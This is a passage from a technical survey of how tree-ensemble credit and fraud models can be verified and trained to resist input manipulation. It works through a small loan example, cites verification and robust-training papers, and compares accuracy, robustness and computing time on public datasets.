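The quickest upper bound adds each tree's best leaf: 0.6 − 0.4 + 0.5 = +0.7. This is above the cutoff of 0, so it doesn't prove that the refusal is stable. But no record can score +0.7, because Tree A's best leaf requires an income of at least 40 and Tree C's requires one below 39. In the three remaining combinations, incomes up to 38 score −0.9, an income of 39 scores −1.7, and an income of 40 scores −0.1. The true maximum is therefore −0.1, which is below the cutoff, so the refusal is stable. With a budget of 3, utilisation could reach 59 and the decision would flip.

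Chen and colleagues turn this reasoning into a graph problem. Every leaf within reach becomes a node, and an edge joins two leaves from different trees if their boxes overlap. The loan model gives five nodes. Tree B's only node has an edge to each of the other four, while Tree A's +0.6 has no edge to Tree C's +0.5. A clique is a set of nodes in which every pair has an edge. The cliques with one leaf from each tree are exactly the combinations that some record can reach, so the highest possible score is the largest sum of leaf values in any such clique.

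Edges compare only two leaves at a time, but if every pair of leaves in a set overlaps, then some record lies in all of them. This is true because leaves are boxes, and it fails for shapes such as circles, three of which can overlap in pairs without sharing a point. On any one feature, the interval that starts last overlaps the interval that ends first, and the values they share lie inside all the other intervals. Choosing one such value for each feature gives a record that lies in every box.

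This gives a more precise account of how hard exact verification is. For K trees with at most n leaves each and d features, the time is at most

min{O(n^K), O((2Kn)^d)}.

The first term comes from trying every combination of leaves. The second comes from a limit on how many of these cliques a graph of d-dimensional boxes can contain. With 100 trees of 8 leaves, the first term is about 10⁹⁰, while the second is about 2.6 million for two features and about 10⁶⁴ for 20. Exact verification is therefore fast when the number of features is small and fixed. This is consistent with the NP-completeness proof because larger logic puzzles in that proof require more features.

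### Merging trees a few at a time

For models with more features, Chen and colleagues use a multi-level algorithm that can stop before finding the exact maximum score. It divides the trees into small groups, typically of two to four, and lists every possible combination of leaves within each group. The overlap of several boxes is itself a box, so each combination behaves like a leaf of one larger tree, with the leaf values added together. Adding up the highest value from each group gives an upper bound on the score. The algorithm can then merge the groups into larger ones and repeat the process, and the bound becomes exact once all the trees are in one group.

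In the loan model, merging Trees A and C produces three combined leaves worth −0.5, −1.3 and +0.3. Adding Tree B's −0.4 to the highest of these gives a bound of −0.1, which is below zero and so completes the proof. Merging Trees A and B first would leave the bound at +0.7 until Tree C was merged too, because A and B test different features and all their leaves within reach overlap.

The table compares the resulting lower bounds with the exact minimum and the black-box search, for standard boosted models under L∞. Times are per record. The exact method was so slow on the forest cover, particle physics and digits datasets that the researchers ran it on 50 records instead of 500.

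| Data | Found by search | Exact minimum | Proven lower bound | Exact time | Multi-level time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.064 | 0.049 | 0.042 | 0.061 s | 0.018 s |
| Forest cover | 0.058 | 0.028 | 0.022 | 355 s | 3.4 s |
| Particle physics | 0.015 | 0.0028 | 0.0022 | 68 min | 1.3 s |
| Web spam | 0.027 | 0.00076 | 0.0005 | 47 s | 0.4 s |
| Digits | 0.070 | 0.011 | 0.011 | 367 s | 5.1 s |

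On all nine standard models, the multi-level algorithm was between 3.4 and 3,163 times faster than the MILP, and its lower bounds were between 66% and 100% of the exact minimum. Dropping the whole-number requirement from the MILP also gives a lower bound, but a poor one. On the particle-physics model, that bound was an eighth of the exact minimum and still took 50 minutes to compute.

The algorithm also accepts a different range for each feature, which suits credit scoring better than a single budget. An auditor can hold the credit-bureau data fixed and let stated income take any value. In the loan model, with utilisation fixed at 62, the maximum is again −0.1, which agrees with the MILP result that misstating income alone cannot get the loan. An auditor could repeat the test for each self-reported field to find which ones could never change the decision on their own.

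### Solvers, abstraction and Veritas

General-purpose logic software can also do the verification. *Verifying Robustness of Gradient Boosted Models* (Einziger, Goldstein and colleagues, 2019) presents VeriGB, a tool built on an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver. Such a solver looks for values that make a formula true, where the formula can combine linear inequalities using "and", "or" and "not". VeriGB writes each leaf as its value and the tests that lead to it, each tree as a choice between its leaves, and the score as the sum of the chosen leaf values. It then adds the requirements that the record stay within the budget and that the decision change. Any solution is a counterexample, a record within the budget that flips the decision. If the solver proves that there is no solution, no change within the budget can flip the decision.

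Both answers are exact, but the solver may run out of time before reaching either. Einziger and colleagues allowed ten minutes per record. On digit models with 100 trees, where each pixel could change by one grey level out of 256, the solver ran out of time on 0.5% of images with trees 3 levels deep, 41.5% at 8 levels and 60% at 10. For the deepest model, it proved 15% of the images stable and found counterexamples for 25%. The true share of stable images could therefore be anywhere from 15% to 75%, so reporting only the 15% would make the model look worse than the evidence shows.

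The same tool did much better on house prices. With fewer than 500 trees it always finished, and with 500 it timed out in 16% of cases. Only six features could change, all of them floor or land areas, which probably explains most of the difference. A loan application with only a few fields that can change looks more like the house-price problem than the digit problem.

A solver that runs out of time on a whole problem may still solve parts of it. In *Verifying Tree Ensembles by Reasoning about Potential Instances*, Devos, Meert and Davis (2020) split the range of inputs into two smaller problems whenever the solver takes too long. They split at the threshold that makes the most leaves unreachable. If the process stops early, the evaluator has a proof for some regions and a list of the undecided ones. An expert may be able to rule out some of those as impossible.

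Abstraction replaces a complicated object with a simpler one that can do everything the original can. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani (2019), in *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles*, replace each tree with the range between its lowest and highest leaf values, then add up the ranges. This is the same quick calculation that gave +0.7 for the loan model. It never misses a violation, but it may be inconclusive. When it is, their tool, VoTE, goes through the possible leaf combinations one by one, dropping a partial combination as soon as two of its tests conflict.

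Sometimes the quick calculation is enough. VoTE needed a fraction of a second to prove that random forests always output probabilities between 0 and 1, since an average of leaf shares can't fall outside that range. For boosted models, the calculated ranges were too wide to prove this, and full enumeration took up to 2.4 hours on a vehicle-collision problem with six inputs. On the same problem, checking forests of 25 trees against small changes to the test records took between 5 and 42 minutes, depending on tree depth. After the researchers added noisy copies of the training data, checking the deepest forest took almost 15 hours. They abandoned a full enumeration of five trees after 72 hours on a digit-recognition problem with 784 inputs.

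Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani also warn that the verifier must handle numbers exactly as the deployed software does. If one uses 32-bit arithmetic and the other 64-bit, a score very close to the cutoff could fall above it in one and below it in the other.

Veritas, the graph search described in the previous section as a fast way to find flips, can also prove that none exist. Devos, Meert and Davis designed it to build combinations of leaves one tree at a time (*Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles*, 2020). For each partial combination, it adds the values of the leaves chosen so far to the highest leaf value in each remaining tree, counting only leaves that overlap with all the chosen ones. It always extends the partial combination with the highest total, which is an upper bound on the score.

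In the loan model, the search starts with an upper bound of +0.7 and first chooses a leaf in Tree A. Choosing the +0.6 leaf rules out Tree C's +0.5 leaf, so the bound falls to 0.6 − 0.4 − 0.3 = −0.1. Choosing the −1.0 leaf gives a bound of −0.9. The overall upper bound is therefore −0.1 after one step, which is low enough to complete the proof.

Veritas can also give less weight to the estimate for the remaining trees, so it completes combinations sooner, though they may not be the best ones. Each complete combination corresponds to an actual record, whose score is a lower bound on the maximum. If that score is above the cutoff, Veritas has found a record that flips a refusal. If the upper bound is below the cutoff, no change within the budget can reverse the refusal. When the cutoff lies between the two bounds, the answer is still unknown, but the evaluator can see how far apart the bounds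 are.

Devos and colleagues compared Veritas with the multi-level algorithm on 2,160 random problems for each of four datasets, one of which contained insurance claims. The models had 25 to 500 trees, and each method had 30 seconds per problem. Veritas found the exact maximum three to five times as often as the multi-level algorithm, and its upper bound was better in every case. On a digit-recognition model with 50 trees, Veritas proved that the minimum distance it found was exact 99% of the time.

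| Method | If it finishes | If it runs out of time | Sizes tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-level algorithm | Exact | Lower bound on the distance, or "unknown" at a given budget | 200 trees on digits |
| VeriGB | Proof or counterexample | "Unknown" | 100 trees on digits, 500 on house prices |
| VoTE | Exact | "Unknown", unless the quick bound was enough | 25 trees with six inputs, 300 on digits with 25 pixels free to change at a time |
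| Veritas | Exact | Upper and lower bounds on the score | 500 trees, up to 8 levels deep |

For a lender with a few hundred shallow trees, Veritas looks like the most useful of the four, because even an unfinished run narrows the range of possible answers. But none of these tests used loan applications or card payments.

### Training models that are easy to verify

Verification is slow because the trees interfere with one another, as Trees A and C do over income. In *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles*, Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues (2023) propose training models whose trees cannot interfere in this way. They define the p-spread of an ensemble as the smallest gap between two thresholds on the same feature in different trees, where p stands for the distance measure. An ensemble is large-spread for a budget k if its p-spread is greater than 2k.

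A feature that starts at x can move only between x − k and x + k, a range of length 2k. In a large-spread ensemble, that range can't contain thresholds from two different trees. Changes that affect different trees must therefore use different features, so a manipulator can combine them without one undoing another. This also lets the verifier examine each tree alone and add up the results.

The loan model fails the condition because its two income thresholds are 1 unit apart, and a budget of 2 requires a gap of more than 4. If Tree C's threshold were 35 instead of 39, the condition would hold. Incomes from 36 to 40 would all reach Tree C's −0.3 leaf, and the quick bound, which adds each tree's best leaf, would be exact at 0.6 − 0.4 − 0.3 = −0.1.

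The 2023 method applies to forests in which each tree casts one vote. For 101 trees, the verifier finds the smallest change that flips each tree's vote, then checks whether the 51 smallest changes together fit the budget. This takes little longer than reading the model once, and it works for L0, L1, L2 and L∞.

Boosted trees are harder to verify because they contribute different amounts to the score. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues, 2024) shows that the difficulty depends on how distance is measured. Under L∞, every feature can move by the full budget regardless of the others, so the manipulator can reach the best available leaf in every tree at once. Verification then takes time proportional to the size of the model.

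Under L1, all the changes share one budget, so the manipulator must choose how to divide it. Suppose the budget is 10, a change of 6 gains 0.5 in one tree, and a change of 5 gains 0.4 in each of two others. Taking the largest gain first leaves 4, which is too little for either of the others, while taking the two smaller gains gives 0.8 in total. This is a version of the knapsack problem, choosing the most valuable items that fit under a weight limit.

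The proof of NP-hardness uses another classic problem, which is to decide whether some of the whole numbers in a list add up exactly to a target. Each number becomes a tree with a single test on its own feature. Crossing the test's threshold uses up almost exactly that number from the budget and raises the score by the same number. The budget and the cutoff are both set to the target, so the decision flips only if some of the numbers add up to it. Similar constructions cover L0 and L2. The problem is at least as hard when the budget is in money, since L1 is the special case in which every unit of change costs the same.

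The verifier can fill in a table of the best gain for each number of trees and each amount of budget, which is fast when the budget is a small whole number. For L0 and L1, checking 500 records took 1 to 8 seconds.

These restrictions reduced accuracy somewhat. Voting forests lost at most 0.03 in most tests, but on malware data the accuracy of a 101-tree forest fell from 0.98 to 0.88. Boosted models lost nothing under L∞ and up to 0.03 under L0 and L1. Verification was usually much faster. Verifying a large-spread forest on the whole digit test set took 129 seconds. SILVA, an abstraction-based verifier, took 22,220 seconds on an ordinary forest of the same size and left 168 images undecided, even with two minutes allowed for each.

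The accuracy results may not carry over to credit. Every dataset in these two papers had at least 254 features, so the trees could easily use different ones, and the L∞ budgets never exceeded 3% of a feature's range. Utilisation runs from 0 to 100, so at most 25 trees in a large-spread model could test it with a budget of 2 points, and at most five with a budget of 10. A boosted credit model that relies on a few strong features across hundreds of trees might lose considerably more accuracy than the models in these papers did.

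### From one applicant to all possible applicants

All the proofs so far concern records close to one particular applicant, but an auditor may want a guarantee for every possible applicant. No model that approves some people and refuses others can be stable for everyone, because records just either side of its decision boundary get different decisions. Researchers have therefore studied narrower properties.

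A model is sensitive to a chosen set of features if two records, anywhere in the range of inputs, differ only in those features and receive clearly different outputs. Ahmad and colleagues (2025) proved that finding such a pair is NP-hard and built a tool that nevertheless finds pairs in reasonably large models, according to *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (Naik, Garg and colleagues, 2026). The loan model is sensitive to income because of the jump in score between 39 and 40. A lender wants income to matter, but the same result for an unchecked field, such as the stated purpose of the loan, would be more worrying. For a protected characteristic such as age, it could be evidence of discrimination.

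An auditor can also search all inputs for glitches, where the score jumps one way and then back. Chandra and colleagues give the example of a university that rejects applicants with grades of 8.6 and 8.7 but accepts one with 8.65. They measure a glitch by dividing the smaller of its two jumps in score by the distance between the outer points. In the loan model, at a utilisation of 59, incomes of 38, 39 and 40 score −0.1, −0.9 and +0.7. The jumps are 0.8 and 1.6 and the distance is 2, so the size is 0.8/2 = 0.4 per thousand of income. If the lender lowered the cutoff to −0.5, it would approve incomes of 38 and 40 but refuse 39, and an applicant who earned 39 could get the loan by understating their income.

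A glitch is better evidence of a fault than an ordinary decision flip. Chandra and colleagues ran the multi-level verifier around 2,200 test records of a published model and found 258 robustness violations. In 35 of them, nearby training records had different true outcomes, so the model had reason to place a boundary there. In 137, all the nearby training records had the same outcome, and in the other 86 there were no training records nearby. A flip near a record is therefore sometimes justified, but it is hard to think of a reason to refuse only the middle one of three applicants who differ in a single feature. A model whose score can never fall as income rises has no glitches in income.

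Naik and colleagues built XCount to measure how common sensitivity is, which a single sensitive pair can't show. It counts sensitive regions, where a region is one cell of the input space, like the six cells in the loan model's table. A cell is sensitive if another cell matches it on every feature except the chosen one, lies within a set number of threshold crossings, and has a score that differs by more than a chosen margin. With income as the chosen feature, one crossing allowed and a margin of 1, the cells with an income of 39 and those with 40 or more are sensitive, which makes four of the six.

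Two of those four cells have a utilisation of 60 or more, where the lender refuses everyone. XCount's measure depends on the difference in score, so it can include cells where no decision would change. It also gives a cell with no applicants the same weight as one with thousands. To find out how many customers were affected, a lender would have to match the cells to its own records.

Counting is harder than finding one example, so XCount estimates the total within a margin of error and at a confidence level that the user sets. It splits the problem into overlapping parts, counts each part, and corrects for the overlaps. Naik and colleagues tested it on 3,194 problems from ten datasets, using ensembles of 10 to 100 trees, each 3 to 6 levels deep. It was about ten times faster than the alternatives. They also found that regularisation, which penalises complicated models during training, reduced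 the number of sensitive regions.

### What a certificate omits

A certificate is useful only if its budget covers the changes an applicant could realistically make. The proof that the refused applicant cannot get the loan by moving each input up to 2 units is correct, but moving them up to 3 units can flip the decision, and someone who misstates income isn't limited to either amount. A sensible budget would cover every value the form accepts for an unchecked field, and any reduction in a card balance that the applicant could afford to repay.

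Engineered features make it harder to choose a budget, because a verifier changes the model's inputs while a fraudster changes the raw data used to compute them. Suppose a card has made five payments today, averaging $40. A sixth payment of $1,000 raises the count by only 1 but lifts the average to $200. A budget that allows each feature to move by 5% would miss this change, even though a single purchase causes it. The same budget may also include combinations that no series of payments could produce, such as a higher count with no change in the time since the last payment.

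A proof that covers impossible combinations of feature values is still valid, because a decision that is stable across both possible and impossible records is stable across the possible ones. But impossible combinations can prevent a proof or produce a counterexample that nobody could submit. Devos and colleagues exclude them by adding rules about the data, which they call background knowledge. Extra constraints do the same in the MILP. These rules remove false alarms but do not fix a budget that is too small to cover a real purchase.

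False documents are a different problem because the lender never sees the true record. A certificate for the submitted record still covers small lies. If an approval is stable within 2 units and the applicant overstated their income by 1, the truthful application would have been approved too. A forged payslip that turns an income of 20 into 60 is far outside that range. With a stolen identity, every field may be accurate for the person named on the form, and the model may correctly predict that this person would repay. The certificate does not show whether that person is the one applying.

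## Training tree ensembles to resist manipulation

If verification shows that small changes flip many decisions, a lender can retrain the model to make it harder to manipulate. Ordinary training looks for the model with the least error on past cases. Robust training looks for the model with the least error after a manipulator has changed every case in the worst possible way:

minimise over models Σᵢ max loss(model(xᵢ′), yᵢ)

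Here yᵢ is the true outcome of case i, and the maximum runs over every record xᵢ′ that the manipulator could make from the original xᵢ. *Treant* (Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues, 2019) calls this sum the loss under attack. It is hard to minimise because the worst change depends on the finished model, while training builds the model one split at a time.

### Adversarial boosting

Kantchelian and colleagues tried the most direct remedy, training on manipulated examples, with their model for telling handwritten 2s from 6s. In each round of boosting, their program altered up to 28 pixels in each of the 11,876 training images, choosing the changes that most harmed the current model's predictions. It then fitted the next tree to both the original and altered images, all with their correct labels. After 1,000 rounds, the model had trained on more than 11 million altered images. The trees had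 to be six levels deep instead of four, but the test error was slightly lower than before, at 0.20%.

Flipping the new model's prediction required changing more pixels than for any other model in the comparison. Under L1, L2 and L∞, however, the new model was easier to flip than the original boosted model. *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) suggests that the early trees are the cause. Each round's altered images target the ensemble as it stands, so trees from the first rounds stay in the final model without ever training on the later images. Another possible reason is that the training images contained only large changes to a few pixels, so training did not discourage the model from relying on thresholds that tiny changes to many pixels could cross.

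A lender that trains a model to resist one large lie about income could leave it more exposed to small adjustments in several fields. The changes used in training need to match the ones that applicants can make.

### Scoring a split by its worst case

Robust splitting accounts for manipulation when choosing each split. Suppose a lender has data on ten past borrowers, and a manipulator can change each input by up to 2 units.

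| Borrower | Income | Utilisation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 58 | repaid |
| 2 | 30 | 58 | defaulted |
| 3 | 29 | 59 | repaid |
| 4 | 52 | 59 | repaid |
| 5 | 51 | 59 | repaid |
| 6 | 53 | 60 | defaulted |
| 7 | 28 | 60 | defaulted |
| 8 | 32 | 61 | defaulted |
| 9 | 31 | 61 | defaulted |
| 10 | 31 | 61 | repaid |

Ordinary training splits on whether utilisation is below 60. Each side then has four borrowers with one outcome and one with the other, so the average Gini impurity is 0.32 and the split classifies eight of the ten correctly. The best split on income, at 41, has an impurity of 0.417 and classifies seven correctly.

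But all ten borrowers are close enough to the utilisation threshold to cross it. In the worst case, the split classifies none of them correctly and its impurity rises to 0.5, no better than not splitting. Nobody can cross the income threshold, because no one earns between 32 and 50, so that split still classifies seven correctly. Robust training therefore splits on income. The accuracies match those in an illustration by Chen and colleagues.

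Robust splitting tends to move thresholds into gaps in the data. *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks* (Andriushchenko and Hein, 2019) shows this on digit images, where most pixels are fully black or fully white. Almost all of the robust model's thresholds fell between 0.3 and 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, while ordinary training often put them right next to 0 or 1. Income and utilisation have no such gap in their values, so robust training will probably reduce a credit model's accuracy more than a digit model's.

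### Finding the worst case quickly

If n borrowers could cross a threshold, there are 2ⁿ ways to place them, and training has to evaluate thousands of thresholds. For boosted trees, Chen and colleagues check only four cases: nobody moves, all n end up on the left, all n end up on the right, or all n switch sides. They use the worst of the four to approximate the true worst case.

Checking only the four cases can underestimate the worst-case impurity. If the income threshold in the example above were 33, borrowers 8, 9 and 10 could cross it. The most damaging change moves the two defaulters, 8 and 9, and leaves borrower 10 in place, which raises the impurity to 0.5. None of the four cases puts these three borrowers on different sides of the threshold, so the highest impurity among those cases is 0.476.

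Vos and Verwer (2020), in *Efficient Training of Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, replace the four cases with a formula. Their method, GROOT, also lets the user decide who manipulates. A borrower who would repay has no reason to look like a defaulter, so a lender can assume that only defaulters move. The worst case for the split is then the one that makes the mix of outcomes as similar as possible on both sides. Let g_L and g_R be the numbers of repayers on the left and right, b_L and b_R the defaulters who cannot cross, and m the defaulters who can. The manipulator does most damage by placing

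x = (g_L(b_R + m) − b_L·g_R) / (g_L + g_R)

of the movable defaulters on the left, rounded to a whole number between 0 and m. With the threshold at 33, this gives x = (2 × 3 − 2 × 3)/5 = 0. Both movable defaulters go to the right, leaving equal numbers of repayers and defaulters on each side.

GROOT lets users set a separate limit for each feature and direction, such as "income can rise by 5 but not fall", and the share of bad cases that attempt manipulation. In tests on 14 public datasets, none about credit or fraud, single trees trained with GROOT had an average accuracy of about 0.77 when every input could move by 0.1. Ordinary trees averaged 0.56, and the four-case method was about two points behind GROOT. On two of the datasets, ordinary trees were as robust as GROOT's.

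If the manipulation limit is so large that defaulters can state any income they like, they can always even out the share of defaulters on the two sides of an income split, so no such split looks useful. Robust training then ignores stated income, much as if the lender had deleted the field. Checking payslips would let the lender keep using income.

### Later splits that reopen an attack

Choosing each split by its own worst case does not guarantee a robust tree, because a later split can change which manipulation is worst. TREANT, the method of Calzavara and colleagues, is designed to prevent this. In their example, a tree is trained to predict the outcomes of seven records, which are −2, −1, 0, 2, 2, 2 and 2. The manipulator can move only the third record across the first threshold.

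1. An ordinary split puts the first three records on the left and gives the leaves the values −1 and 2. The squared error is 2, but it becomes 5 if the third record crosses.
2. TREANT chooses the leaf values with the crossing in mind. Values of −1.5 and 1.6 reduce the loss under attack to 3.7.
3. Splitting the right-hand group again, on a feature that nobody can change, gives leaves of 1 and 2. This looks like an improvement, but the third record now does more damage by staying on the left, and the loss under attack rises to 3.75.
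4. TREANT therefore constrains the new leaves so that the manipulator gains nothing by switching. It sets the first of them to 1.5 instead of 1, and the loss under attack falls to 3.

The user specifies what the manipulator can do as a set of rules, each of which uses up part of a budget. For example, a rule might let an income between 20 and 40 rise by up to 5 and use 1 unit of the budget. The manipulator can keep applying rules until the budget runs out. These rules describe manipulation in lending more realistically than a single distance does, but the method is slow. In Vos and Verwer's tests, GROOT trained about a hundred times faster and reached similar accuracy under attack.

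On three public datasets, TREANT improved on earlier robust methods by roughly 10% to 20% in ROC AUC, a measure of how well a model ranks bad cases above good ones, against the strongest manipulator tested. *Mitigating Unfairness and Adversarial Attacks in Machine Learning*, a doctoral thesis by Abebe, one of TREANT's developers, reports that the method was also tested on a credit dataset. Calzavara and colleagues also found the four-case trees even easier to evade than adversarially boosted ones, which is hard to reconcile with the two-point gap that Vos and Verwer measured. TREANT's manipulators follow priced rules, while Vos and Verwer's can move every input by the same amount, so a method's ranking may depend on the manipulator it faces.

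*Robust Optimal Classification Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2021) optimises the whole tree at once instead of growing it step by step. For one tree, a record counts as an error if the manipulator can move it to any leaf that gives the wrong answer. This turns the "minimise the maximum" problem into a single minimisation, which a MILP solver or a logic solver can handle. Finding the best tree is NP-complete even without a manipulator, so this approach suits small trees better than ensembles of hundreds of trees.

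### Protecting the sum of the trees

In a boosted model the decision depends on the total score, so Andriushchenko and Hein train each new tree to reduce the worst-case loss of the whole ensemble. They can calculate that loss exactly when every tree has a single test, as in the small loan model. Because each feature can change independently under L∞, they find the worst income for all the income trees together, do the same for utilisation, and add the results. Trees A and C go into one group and Tree B into another, which is why merging A and C gave the exact answer in the previous section.

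Deeper trees combine features, so the exact calculation is no longer fast. The method instead adds up the worst leaf value from each tree, the same quick bound that verifiers use, and trains the model to improve that bound. After pruning, every new tree is guaranteed to lower the bound on the training loss. The table gives error rates in percent for boosted trees, first on unaltered records and then under the worst L∞ change.

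| Data and budget | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Four-case method | Trained on the bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, 0.3 | 0.7 / 81.0 | 0.0 / 27.0 | 0.7 / 13.1 | 0.7 / 6.6 |
| Diabetes, 0.05 | 22.7 / 55.2 | 26.6 / 46.8 | 22.1 / 40.3 | 27.3 / 35.7 |
| RNA sequences, 0.025 | 3.4 / 37.6 | 10.9 / 24.8 | 10.2 / 24.2 | 6.9 / 21.3 |

Training on the bound gave the lowest error under attack on all eight datasets in the main comparison. For these models, the bound was usually within half a percentage point of the true error, so an evaluator could certify them without a slow exact search. But the diabetes model made more mistakes on unaltered records, and none of the datasets were financial.

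### Different costs for each feature and direction

An L∞ budget protects every feature equally, including those that no one can change. In *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) ask an expert to rate the cost of raising and of lowering each feature as negligible, low, medium or high. Each rating sets how far the feature can move in that direction during training. To estimate the worst case for a split, the program goes one by one through the records that could cross the threshold and puts each on whichever side makes the split worse.

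The researchers tested the method on links posted by spammers on Twitter, using 25 features. They rated adding hashtags as cheap for the spammer, for example, but lowering the number of web domains that share the spammer's final server as expensive, because it meant renting more servers that tolerate illegal content. They then used the exact MILP search to find the cheapest evasion, with each change priced to match its rating.

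| Training | Accuracy | False positives | Average cost of evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.4% | 0.9% | 0.010 |
| Four-case, L∞ budget 0.03 | 96.6% | 5.5% | 0.080 |
| Four-case, L∞ budget 0.1 | 91.9% | 12.0% | 0.156 |
| Cost-aware, limits up to 0.08 | 98.2% | 2.1% | 0.099 |
| Cost-aware, limits up to 0.12 | 96.5% | 4.1% | 0.106 |
| Cost-aware, limits up to 0.32 | 93.9% | 9.6% | 0.034 |

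The main result is a 10.6-fold increase in the cost of evasion, from 0.010 to 0.106. The model with limits up to 0.08 looks like a better choice, since it achieves almost the same increase with half the false positives. The model trained with a uniform budget of 0.1 raised the cost further but flagged 12% of harmless links. Wider limits did not reliably help, and the widest in the table led to a much lower cost of evasion than the narrower ones. The ordinary model had only 30 trees, while the others had 150, so model size may explain part of the gains.

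Even the best of these compromises raised the false positive rate from 0.89% to 2.05%. A payment processor with the same increase would wrongly flag 11,600 more of every million legitimate payments.

A credit version would allow almost no change to bureau records but large increases in stated income. Its designers would also have to decide how to treat honest improvement. Training the model to ignore a 4-point fall in utilisation protects it from someone who moves debt between cards for a week, but it also denies credit to someone who has really paid the debt down.

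### Monotonic constraints

A monotonic constraint requires the score to move in only one direction as a feature rises. Lenders often use them to make decisions easier to explain, since a higher income can then never count against an applicant. When boosting software evaluates a split on income, it rejects the split if the higher-income side would get the lower value, and it limits later leaves so they cannot reverse the order. If every tree satisfies the constraint, the ensemble's score does too, because it is the sum of the trees' outputs.

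The constraint prevents anyone from gaining by changing a feature in the direction the model is not meant to reward. In the small loan model, it would rule out the dip that Tree C causes at income 39, so no applicant could gain by understating their income.

Manipulation in the rewarded direction remains possible and can become easier. Suppose the lender removed Tree C and kept the cutoff at 0. The applicant with income 38 and utilisation 62 would score −1.4, and claiming an income of 40 would raise the score to +0.2. In the original model, the dip was a fault, but it prevented this applicant from passing the cutoff with any false income.

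Constraints are more useful when the changes that earn a better score are hard to make. Chen and colleagues describe monotonic malware detectors that Incer and colleagues built on this principle. Adding harmless content to a malicious program is easy and removing its working parts is hard, so additions never lower the detector's score. Similarly, if a fraud score never falls as the number of recent payments rises, a fraudster doesn't benefit from a higher count. But a run of small payments also lowers the average amount, and the fraudster can still gain if the model treats a low average as safer.

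Monotonic models are also much easier to verify. If the score is monotonic in every field that an applicant can misstate, an auditor only has to run the model once, with each of those fields at the most favourable value the form accepts. If the lender would still refuse, no combination of lies in those fields can change the decision.

Monotonicity is a global property because it holds for all inputs, not just those near one applicant. Training can enforce other global properties, such as a cap on how far one feature can move the score. With a cap of 0.5 on stated income, an applicant scoring −0.9 could never get the loan by misstating income, though one scoring −0.3 still might. The large-spread condition is also global, but it makes manipulation easier to calculate without making it harder to carry out.

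### Accuracy and computing time on financial data

Most of these training experiments used digits, medical records or spam. Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025), in *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, compared eight methods on six datasets, including two financial ones, the 1,000 loans in the German Credit data and a sample of at most 10,000 card payments from the IEEE-CIS fraud data. For each dataset, they looked for an L∞ budget at which an ordinary random forest would lose about a tenth of its accuracy. They tuned every method for accuracy both with and without attacks. Each cell gives median accuracy, then accuracy under attack, then training time in seconds.

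| Method | German Credit | Card fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary forest | 0.73 / 0.70 / 0.04 | 0.77 / 0.10 / 0.32 |
| Ordinary boosting | 0.69 / 0.66 / 0.22 | 0.76 / 0.03 / 2.2 |
| Forest trained on noisy data | 0.78 / 0.50 / 1.7 | no result |
| GROOT forest | 0.70 / 0.69 / 0.57 | 0.77 / 0.76 / 2.5 |
| Four-case forest | 0.74 / 0.71 / 0.15 | 0.76 / 0.73 / 2.2 |
| Four-case boosting | 0.73 / 0.70 / 0.37 | 0.74 / 0.41 / 3.1 |
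| TREANT forest | 0.69 / 0.66 / 1,443 | no result |
| Andriushchenko and Hein's boosting | 0.73 / 0.72 / 15 | 0.78 / 0.78 / 2,823 |

The credit results provide little support for robust training. The best method beat an ordinary forest by only two points under attack. Because 700 of the 1,000 loans in this dataset were good, a lender that approved everyone would score 0.70 on both measures, and no manipulation could change that. Accuracy is a poor measure of performance when one outcome is much more common. Gerlach and colleagues similarly suspect that some boosted models gained robustness on the fraud data by mostly predicting the larger class.

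On card fraud, ordinary models failed almost completely under attack, while GROOT lost one point and took only a few seconds to train. The ordinary forest's result is surprising because the budget was meant to reduce such a forest's accuracy by a tenth. This may be because the researchers tuned the forests separately at the two stages.

The fraud budget was also tiny, at 0.00015. Even if features were scaled from 0 to 1, an amount with a range of $10,000 could change by only $1.50. The ordinary models evidently had thresholds very close to many of the payments, and robust training moved those thresholds away. This is worth doing because it has little downside, but it doesn't show that the model would resist a fraudster who cuts a purchase from $900 to $400.

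GROOT and four-case forests were fast to train, but verifying them with the exact MILP took 10 to 100 times longer than training them. Ordinary and four-case boosted models were the quickest to verify, taking roughly a tenth as long as most forests, but they were also among the least robust. A lender that tunes a model for robustness has to verify every candidate it tries, so verification time matters during training too.

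## Experiments on public credit and fraud data

Several research groups have limited their attacks on public financial data to fields that a borrower or fraudster could plausibly change, rather than letting every input change by the same amount. One group has put a price on each change. These choices often affect the results more than the type of model does.

### What the datasets contain

Most of the experiments use the same few datasets. The table shows the four in *FraudBench*.

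| Dataset | Records | Share of bad cases | Fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | 1,340,968 loans | 20.0% defaulted | 63, with readable names |
| IEEE-CIS | 590,540 online payments | 3.5% fraudulent | 392, partly readable |
| European cards | 284,807 card payments | 0.17% fraudulent | 30, of which 28 are anonymised |
| Sparkov | 1,296,675 simulated card payments | 0.6% fraudulent | 11, with readable names |

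Lending Club, a US peer-to-peer lender, published fields such as income, loan purpose and number of open accounts. An analyst can judge which of these fields a borrower controls and what rules link them. The same is true of Home Credit, a dataset of about 300,000 loan applicants. IEEE-CIS has a few readable fields, such as card type and email domain, but many others are internal risk measures with no public explanation.

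The European card data covers two days in 2013. To protect cardholders, its publishers used principal component analysis, which replaces the original fields with weighted mixtures of them. Only the time and amount of each payment are still readable. Outsiders cannot tell whether changing one mixture corresponds to changing a dozen original fields at once or to nothing a fraudster could do.

*Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025), a review of 53 papers, lists three requirements for a feasible input. The manipulator must be able to change the fields, every value must be valid for its field, and linked fields must still be consistent with each other. Researchers can check all three on the Lending Club or Home Credit data, but hardly any of them on the European card data.

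### Why accuracy misleads when fraud is rare

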